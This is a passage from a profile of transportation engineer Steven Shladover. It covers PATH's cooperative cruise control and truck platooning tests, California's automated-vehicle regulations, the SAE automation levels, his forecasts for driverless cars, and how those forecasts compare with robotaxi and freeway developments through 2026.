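Vicente Milanés, who worked at PATH with support from a Fulbright program, led tests of cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). Milanés, Shladover and colleagues reported the results in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (2014). They used four production Infiniti M56s, again from Nissan, which paid for the work. The first car was programmed to speed up and slow down between 25.5 and 29.5 meters per second, with each cycle sharper than the last, up to 0.1 g (about 1 meter per second squared). The other three followed it, first using factory ACC at its shortest time gap, 1.1 seconds, and then using PATH's CACC at 0.6 seconds.

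With ACC, when the first car braked at 0.1 g, the fourth braked at 0.3 g. On average, each car braked about 44 percent harder than the one in front. The fourth car was still accelerating after the first had begun to brake. With CACC, the fourth car braked more gently than the first, even though the time gaps were little more than half as long. The CACC controller used data from both the first car and the car directly ahead, giving more weight to the car directly ahead.

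Nissan's engineers had designed their ACC with string stability in mind, and it was more stable than some competing systems. Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, found that a simple formula reproduced its behavior well. It is the textbook rule for guideway vehicles, with *p* = 0.23 for the spacing error and *q* = 0.07 for the speed difference, except that the desired distance now grows with speed. For a time gap of *h* seconds, a line of such cars avoids amplifying disturbances at every frequency only if

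*p h*² + 2*q h* ≥ 2.

The left side is 0.43 at a time gap of 1.1 seconds and only 1.42 at 2.2 seconds, the longest setting. The line would need a gap of about 2.7 seconds to be stable. The 1.42 and 2.7-second figures are rough, because Milanés and Shladover fitted the formula to tests at 1.1 seconds.

They also used the formula to simulate longer lines. When the leader of five ACC cars slowed from 30 to 26 meters per second, the last car slowed to 20. A tenth car would have stopped completely if all the drivers had left ACC on. The test drivers found the oscillations unacceptable, so real drivers would probably have intervened well before then.

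Most earlier studies had predicted that ACC would help traffic flow, because their models left out the delays in real sensors, engines and brakes. Shladover's work with VanderWerf had suggested that a moderate share of ACC cars could smooth out disturbances at some settings. The road tests are better evidence, and they make a stronger case for adding radios than the 2012 capacity figures did, because widespread ACC might make traffic worse without them.

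The tests were mild, though, with four identical cars, almost perfect radio reception and no emergency stops. In another test, a car cut in ahead of a CACC car, leaving it a gap of 0.42 seconds. The CACC car braked, dropped back and then closed up smoothly after the other car left. For safety, the team started this test at a gap of 1.1 seconds, so it does not show what would happen with a starting gap of 0.6 seconds. The team also did not repeat the speed pattern with human drivers, which would have shown directly whether ACC was worse than they were.

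### Trucks

PATH's truck research was also meant to save fuel. A truck close behind another meets less air resistance and reduces the suction at the back of the truck in front, so both use less fuel.

Browand, McArthur and Radovich (2004), in *Fuel Saving Achieved in the Field Test of Two Tandem Trucks*, measured how much fuel two trucks saved by driving close together on an unused runway at Crows Landing, California. Drivers steered while a computer held the spacing at distances from 3 to 10 meters. The average saving for the two trucks was about 11 percent at 3 to 4 meters and 8 percent at 8 to 10 meters. At 10 meters, the rear truck saved about 10 percent and the front truck about 6 percent. The trailers were empty or lightly loaded. Full loads would make these percentages smaller, because a heavier truck burns more fuel to overcome rolling resistance while air resistance stays the same.

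In *Automated Truck Platoon Control*, Lu and Shladover (2011) went on to test three tractor-trailers that coordinated by radio ten times a second. The trucks accelerated, braked, climbed and descended grades, and joined and left the platoon, at gaps of 4 to 10 meters. The most complete fuel data were for a 6-meter gap, where the lead truck saved 4 to 5 percent and the two followers saved 10 to 14 percent. Strong winds made the results depend heavily on the direction of travel, so it was hard to tell how much more the trucks would save at 4 meters.

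At 55 miles per hour, 6 meters is a time gap of about a quarter of a second, much shorter than the gaps in PATH's CACC cars. In 2014, Shladover and colleagues noted that all the fuel research they cited had used fixed distances, and that nobody had yet shown that CACC's constant time gaps saved fuel. PATH and Volvo Trucks then built a three-truck CACC system and tested it in October 2016 at a Canadian government test track. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Fuel-economy testing of a three-vehicle truck platooning system* (2018) reports fuel savings of 5.2 to 7.8 percent, and up to 14.2 percent with aerodynamic trailers.

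In 2017 the trucks hauled containers around the Port of Los Angeles and along Interstate 110 while public officials watched (FleetOwner, 2017). According to Caltrans, the three-truck platoon drove 5,500 miles on state highways at 55 miles per hour without incident. That is a good sign for the controls but weak evidence of safety, since American trucks travel tens of millions of miles for every fatal crash.

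Shladover also led a study of dedicated lanes for truck platoons in Chicago. His team worked with local and regional agencies to plan a network of truck lanes on underused railroad land, connecting the terminals where containers move between trains and trucks. They simulated its effects on freight and regional traffic. By his account in *Steven Shladover*, which gives no figures, the lanes alone brought considerable benefits, and phasing in automated platoons improved the ratio of benefits to costs. The plan offered a way around the main political objection to automated highways, because ordinary trucks could use the lanes from the start.

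### Standards, committees and awards

CACC requires manufacturers to cooperate, because their cars have to interpret each other's messages and respond in compatible ways, and manufacturers have very different approaches to speed control. Shladover worked on problems like these as head of the US delegation to ISO TC204/WG14, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization. The group writes standards for systems that warn drivers of hazards or control part of the driving. Its ACC standard, for example, sets performance requirements and tests but leaves the design to the manufacturer.

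He also served on National Research Council study committees on intelligent transportation systems and unmanned ground vehicles, and spent three months as a visiting professor at the University of Tokyo. The table combines information from his curriculum vitae, the control council's profile *Steven E. Shladover* and a 2023 biography from the Transportation Research Board.

| Date | Position or award |
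|---|---|
| 1991 to 1997 | Chair, Advanced Vehicle Control and Safety Systems Committee, Intelligent Transportation Society of America (ITS America) |
| Early 1990s to at least 2023 | Leader of the US delegation, ISO TC204/WG14 |
| 1995 to 1996 | Chair, Dynamic Systems and Control Division, American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) |
| 2004 to 2010 | Chair, Committee on Intelligent Transportation Systems, Transportation Research Board |
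| 2008 | Charles Stark Draper Innovative Practice Award, ASME Dynamic Systems and Control Division |
| 2011 | Control Engineering Practice Award, American Automatic Control Council |
| 2013 to 2019 | Chair, Committee on Vehicle-Highway Automation, Transportation Research Board |
| By 2023 | Delco Electronics Award for Intelligent Transportation Systems, SAE (the engineering society behind the SAE levels) |

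## Regulation and public forecasts about driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

In September 2012, California passed a law on cars that might not need a driver. It gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) until January 1, 2015 to write rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads and for letting the public use them. The DMV asked PATH for technical advice. PATH's six-person team included Shladover, whose standards work mostly dealt with systems that help a driver, and Christopher Nowakowski, his coauthor on the 16-driver trial of cooperative cruise control.

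### Rules without standards

The DMV licensed drivers and registered cars. Nowakowski and Shladover (2014) pointed out in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* that it had no history of regulating complicated technology. Vehicle safety standards had been a federal responsibility since 1966, and the DMV had no technical standards for automated driving to cite. It risked exposing the public to immature systems if its rules were too loose and holding back a California industry if they were too strict.

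Testing was the easier part to regulate. Prototypes are expected to fail, so the safety of a test depends on the driver as well as the car. PATH's team found that manufacturers with testing programs all chose responsible drivers, trained them well and followed written safety procedures. The systems differed too much for a single rule, so the team recommended that the DMV look for these practices and judge each application separately. The testing rules took effect in September 2014 and required a driver in the seat, ready to take over.

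For public use, the team separated competency (how well a car deals with traffic) from functional safety (how well it copes with its own faults). A car that handles every intersection correctly is still dangerous if a computer failure leaves it without brakes. The auto industry had an international standard for functional safety, but it relied on a driver always being available as a backup. No standard existed for competency, and developing one would have taken far longer than the DMV had. The team concluded that the DMV could do no more than list the minimum driving behaviors a car must manage and check that the manufacturer had tested them. Passing would be necessary but not sufficient to show that a car was safe.

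The California DMV tried to go further in its first draft of deployment regulations, described in its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015). The draft required an independent organization to test each vehicle on key maneuvers. It also required a licensed driver on board, which ruled out driverless cars for the time being. The DMV asked PATH to run a peer review of the list of behaviors.

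California's DMV had dropped both requirements by March 2017. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that the department could not formulate pass/fail criteria for all the independent testers to use, so their results would not have been comparable. The department also proposed to allow driverless cars, because manufacturers had by then developed them. The state approved the new rules in February 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2018). California opened its roads to driverless cars without the independent driving test it had first wanted, largely because there was no standard to test against, as PATH had said in 2014.

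Shladover also thought the state had skipped the more basic question of how safe an automated car has to be, which he raised in *Connected and Automated Vehicle Policy Development for California* (2017). He considered matching an average driver the obvious minimum, but other people wanted cars 2, 10 or even 100 times safer. A stricter target means a longer wait and a higher price, and he wanted Californians to debate that trade-off openly. He also urged the DMV to allow tests of heavy automated trucks and experiments with ordinary people at the wheel. In *Regulatory challenges for road vehicle automation* (2019), Shladover and Nowakowski added that responsibility for crashes and traffic violations would have to shift from drivers toward manufacturers.

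Deliberate attacks were another danger. In *Potential Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, Petit and Shladover (2015) analyzed threats to cars that rely on their own sensors and to cars that also exchange data by radio. The threats to radio-linked cars mattered especially to PATH, whose designs depended on radio. For example, a forged message that the car ahead is braking hard could make the car behind brake needlessly, unless it checks the message against its radar. Petit and Shladover concluded that automated cars would need considerably more redundancy than many people expected.

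### The SAE levels

Shladover complained that people used "driverless," "self-driving" and "autonomous" for very different machines. He preferred the SAE levels, which date from 2014. The examples in the table come from his slides for a May 2015 talk, *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges* (Shladover, 2015).

| SAE level | Who does what | Shladover's example |
|---|---|---|
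| 0 | The driver does all the driving | None given |
| 1 | The system controls either speed and spacing or steering | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system controls both, and the driver watches the road | Adaptive cruise control with lane keeping |
| 3 | The system drives and watches the road in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked | Traffic jam pilot |
| 4 | The system drives in certain conditions and needs no human backup there | Driverless valet parking |
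| 5 | The system drives wherever and whenever a person could | Automated taxi |

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for. At level 4, the domain can be as narrow as a single street on a sunny day or as broad as an entire state in any weather, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs*. A level 5 car has no such limits, but on a given trip it may look the same to a passenger as a level 4 car.

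### Why he expected a long wait

In June 2016, Shladover made his case to the general public in a Scientific American article, *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*. Much of the public believed that fully automated cars would arrive soon, which he blamed on loose terminology, vague marketing and journalists' preference for exciting forecasts.

Shladover's first argument was that human drivers are safer than their reputation suggests. In the United States in 2011, a fatal crash happened about once in every 3.3 million hours of driving, and a crash with injuries about once in every 64,000 hours. He argued that an automated car should be at least as safe.

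At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, 3.3 million hours is about 100 million miles. The research organization RAND gives a similar figure for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated system is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of covering *N* million miles without a fatal crash is

*e*^(−*N*/100).

A system only as safe as human drivers would have a 37 percent chance of going 100 million miles without a fatal crash, so a clean record at that distance could easily be luck. The chance falls to 5 percent at 300 million miles. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its system is at least as safe as people. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Shladover estimated that hundreds of millions of miles, if not billions, would be needed, which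 made road testing impractical as a condition for sale.

By the same calculation, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 1.9 million miles, so a driverless fleet can collect useful evidence on injuries about fifty times sooner than on deaths. That evidence cannot rule out a rare fault that kills people, the kind of failure that worried Shladover most.

He next argued that engineers had no way to prove such complex software was safe. Formal methods, which work like mathematical proofs for computer programs, could handle only very simple applications. Software verification and validation already accounted for half the cost of a new aircraft, and he considered aircraft software much simpler. An autopilot rarely has to deal with more than one or two other aircraft and has tens of seconds to make a decision, while a driverless car has to track dozens of objects and react in fractions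 of a second.

In his 2015 slides he had quantified the comparison, estimating that automating a car was ten orders of magnitude, or ten billion times, harder. He counted, among other things, three factors of ten for more precise distance measurements, two for shorter reaction times and three for the lower acceptable cost, then subtracted four because carmakers would produce so many more units. Each difference is real, but the total does not measure anything, let alone a number of years, because making a sensor cheaper and making a reaction faster are different kinds of difficulty.

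Sensing was the next obstacle. A car must almost never miss a dangerous object and must rarely brake for a harmless one. Making the system less likely to miss dangerous objects usually makes it brake for more harmless ones. A car that checks the road ahead ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will brake needlessly about every 28 hours of driving, possibly with a truck close behind.

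Aircraft builders deal with failures by installing several copies of critical equipment. Shladover thought carmakers could not afford to do the same, because ordinary people had to be able to buy the cars. His slides put the acceptable cost at about $3,000 per vehicle. This argument is much weaker for a taxi fleet, because a taxi earns money all day and professionals maintain it. He and his PATH colleagues had given the same reasons in 2004 for expecting trucks and buses to be automated before cars.

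Finally, he doubted that machine learning would solve the problem. Two identical cars that kept learning from their own experience would behave differently after a year, so testing one would reveal little about the other. A company can avoid this by training one version of the software, freezing it, and installing the same copy in every car. The objection in his slides, that designers cannot anticipate every hazard or be sure what a learned system will do when it meets one they missed, is harder to answer.

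### The forecasts

Shladover had been telling people that level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but some of them began quoting him as saying that it would arrive in 2040. In the 2016 article he changed the date to 2075, adding that it could certainly come sooner, "but not by much." He gave no new technical reason for the extra 35 years, so the later date seems to have been partly a way to stop the misquotation.

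Shladover thought level 3 automation might never happen outside slow traffic jams, where the worst collision would be a fender bender. A driver who has been allowed to stop paying attention may be daydreaming or asleep when it is time to take over. Some carmakers had told him they would not attempt level 3.

For level 4 he was optimistic, and expected several uses within ten years:

- valet parking in garages closed to pedestrians and ordinary cars
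- low-speed shuttles on campuses, in business parks and in pedestrian zones
- more highly automated buses and trucks in lanes of their own, with driverless ones "eventually" following a human-driven leader in platoons
- private cars that drive themselves on designated stretches of freeway, probably only in good weather

He expected the freeway cars to be the most widespread of these. His 2015 slides had given them a starting date of "2020 – 2025?".

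He kept to this general position after he retired. An October 2018 talk was to include "conservative estimates" of when each level of automation would arrive in each setting and how much longer it would take to spread through the vehicle fleet, according to the abstract in UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies' *Practical Challenges to Deploying Highly Automated Vehicles* (2018). On July 8, 2025, Paul Perrone, who heads a robotics company, interviewed him for the podcast *DRIVEN*. They discussed the industry's unmet promises, how AI drivers differ from conventional control systems, and the rare events that make safety hard to establish. The summary of the episode, *Autonomy Then and Now*, contains no revised dates.

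### Robotaxis

By August 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In November it provided more than half a million trips a week and operated in 15 American cities. In *Waymo’s metric for 2026 success*, Burnett had reported a target of one million paid rides a week by the end of the year.

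Waymo's cars are level 4 because they drive only in areas the company has mapped and approved, so they do not refute Shladover's date for level 5. But his 2016 list had no city taxis, and the article included the joke that where pedestrians might run into the road, "we should probably just walk or take the subway." Waymo's service conflicts more directly with his 2015 slides, which gave the automated taxi as an example of level 5 and put that level "many decades" away. Automated taxis turned out not to need level 5, since a company can build a business in a few cities and decline trips elsewhere.

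The safety evidence is good but does not yet show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Chen and Shladover examined early data from San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per million miles than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's had more. Chen and Shladover judged the samples too small to show whether automated cars were safer than people. The Uber trips were also from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic.

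Waymo has driven far more since then, and its published analyses show substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable streets. Its 200 million miles are still short of the 300 million needed to judge deaths. A system only as safe as the average driver would have about a 14 percent chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash, so even a clean record would not be conclusive. Missy Cummings, an engineer and prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, set a similar threshold of at least 250 million miles in the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings* and thought it would take years to reach. Waymo is now close to it. However, the national average includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo has changed its software many times, so reaching either threshold will not be a clean test of the current system.

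### Freeways

Shladover expected automated driving to come to freeways before ordinary streets, because freeways have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. Waymo started on city streets instead, and began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. One explanation is that a car whose software can't handle a situation can often just stop on a city street, while a car that stops in a freeway lane becomes a hazard. Hard braking also takes about 56 meters at 65 miles per hour, compared with about 8 at 25.

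The service had problems within months. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) describes how seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed Bay Area lanes on May 18, 2026. Waymo suspended freeway trips, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered another construction closure, near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from November 11 until the company could show that it had fixed the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and also paused freeway rides in other states.

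The incidents support one of Shladover's less noticed proposals. In 2017 he urged California to create a comprehensive real-time database of work zones and emergency operations for automated vehicles. Road crews usually know about a closure before the first car reaches it, and a message from them would give the car a second source of information if it misread the cones. Such a message might not have been enough, because in some of the May cases the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

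Shladover's main freeway forecast, which was for private cars, did not come true on time. The ten years he gave ended in June 2026 without such cars becoming widespread. In March, The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Waymo was still exploring the idea with Toyota.

### Level 3, trucks and garages

Level 3 did reach the market. Honda leased a small number of cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany the following year, limited to 60 km/h. Both systems fit the exception Shladover had made for slow traffic. In 2025 Mercedes raised its German limit to 95 km/h, a speed at which a collision is much more serious than a fender bender. "Never" was too strong, though level 3 has remained a rare and expensive option.

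Truck automation also took a different course from the one he described. Daimler, one of the largest truck makers, gave up on platooning in 2019 because the fuel savings were smaller than it had hoped, especially when traffic broke up the platoons. In 2025 Aurora, an American company, began running single driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston on an interstate with no lane set aside for them. It soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

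Shladover's forecasts about garages and shuttles were more accurate, at least about what was feasible. German authorities approved a driverless parking service at Stuttgart airport in 2022, and many cities and campuses have tried low-speed shuttles, often with an attendant on board. Both remain much smaller than the robotaxi business.

### The case against his caution

Companies such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that much of the 2016 argument is wrong. They are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network takes in raw sensor data and produces steering commands. If that works, engineers will not have to foresee every situation, because the network will learn to handle new ones from experience. Better training could then quickly expand the conditions in which a car can drive itself, and the forecast of 2075 would look far too late.

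Waymo's experience supports both sides. It has replaced many small, specialized models with fewer, larger ones, so machine learning has contributed far more than Shladover expected. It also put cars into service without the mathematical proof of safety that he thought engineers would need. But Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale of its operations. Waymo still uses detailed maps and combines cameras with radar and lidar. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in saying so, since Waymo's competitor Tesla relies on cameras alone.

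Shladover also measured success differently from most of the companies. Scientific American's *The Road to Self-Driving Cars* (2016) quotes a lecture in which he called automated driving "a tool for solving transportation problems." He argued that cars had to communicate with one another and with the road for automation to relieve congestion or save much energy. Robotaxis have shown that a car can drive through a city without that kind of cooperation, but not that a freeway lane can carry more traffic without it.

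Shladover's 2075 date for level 5 may also matter less than it seemed to in 2016. A level 4 service can keep adding cities, roads and kinds of weather without ever meeting the definition of level 5. If it eventually covers nearly every trip people want to make, most passengers would not notice that it falls short of level 5, even if his date is right.
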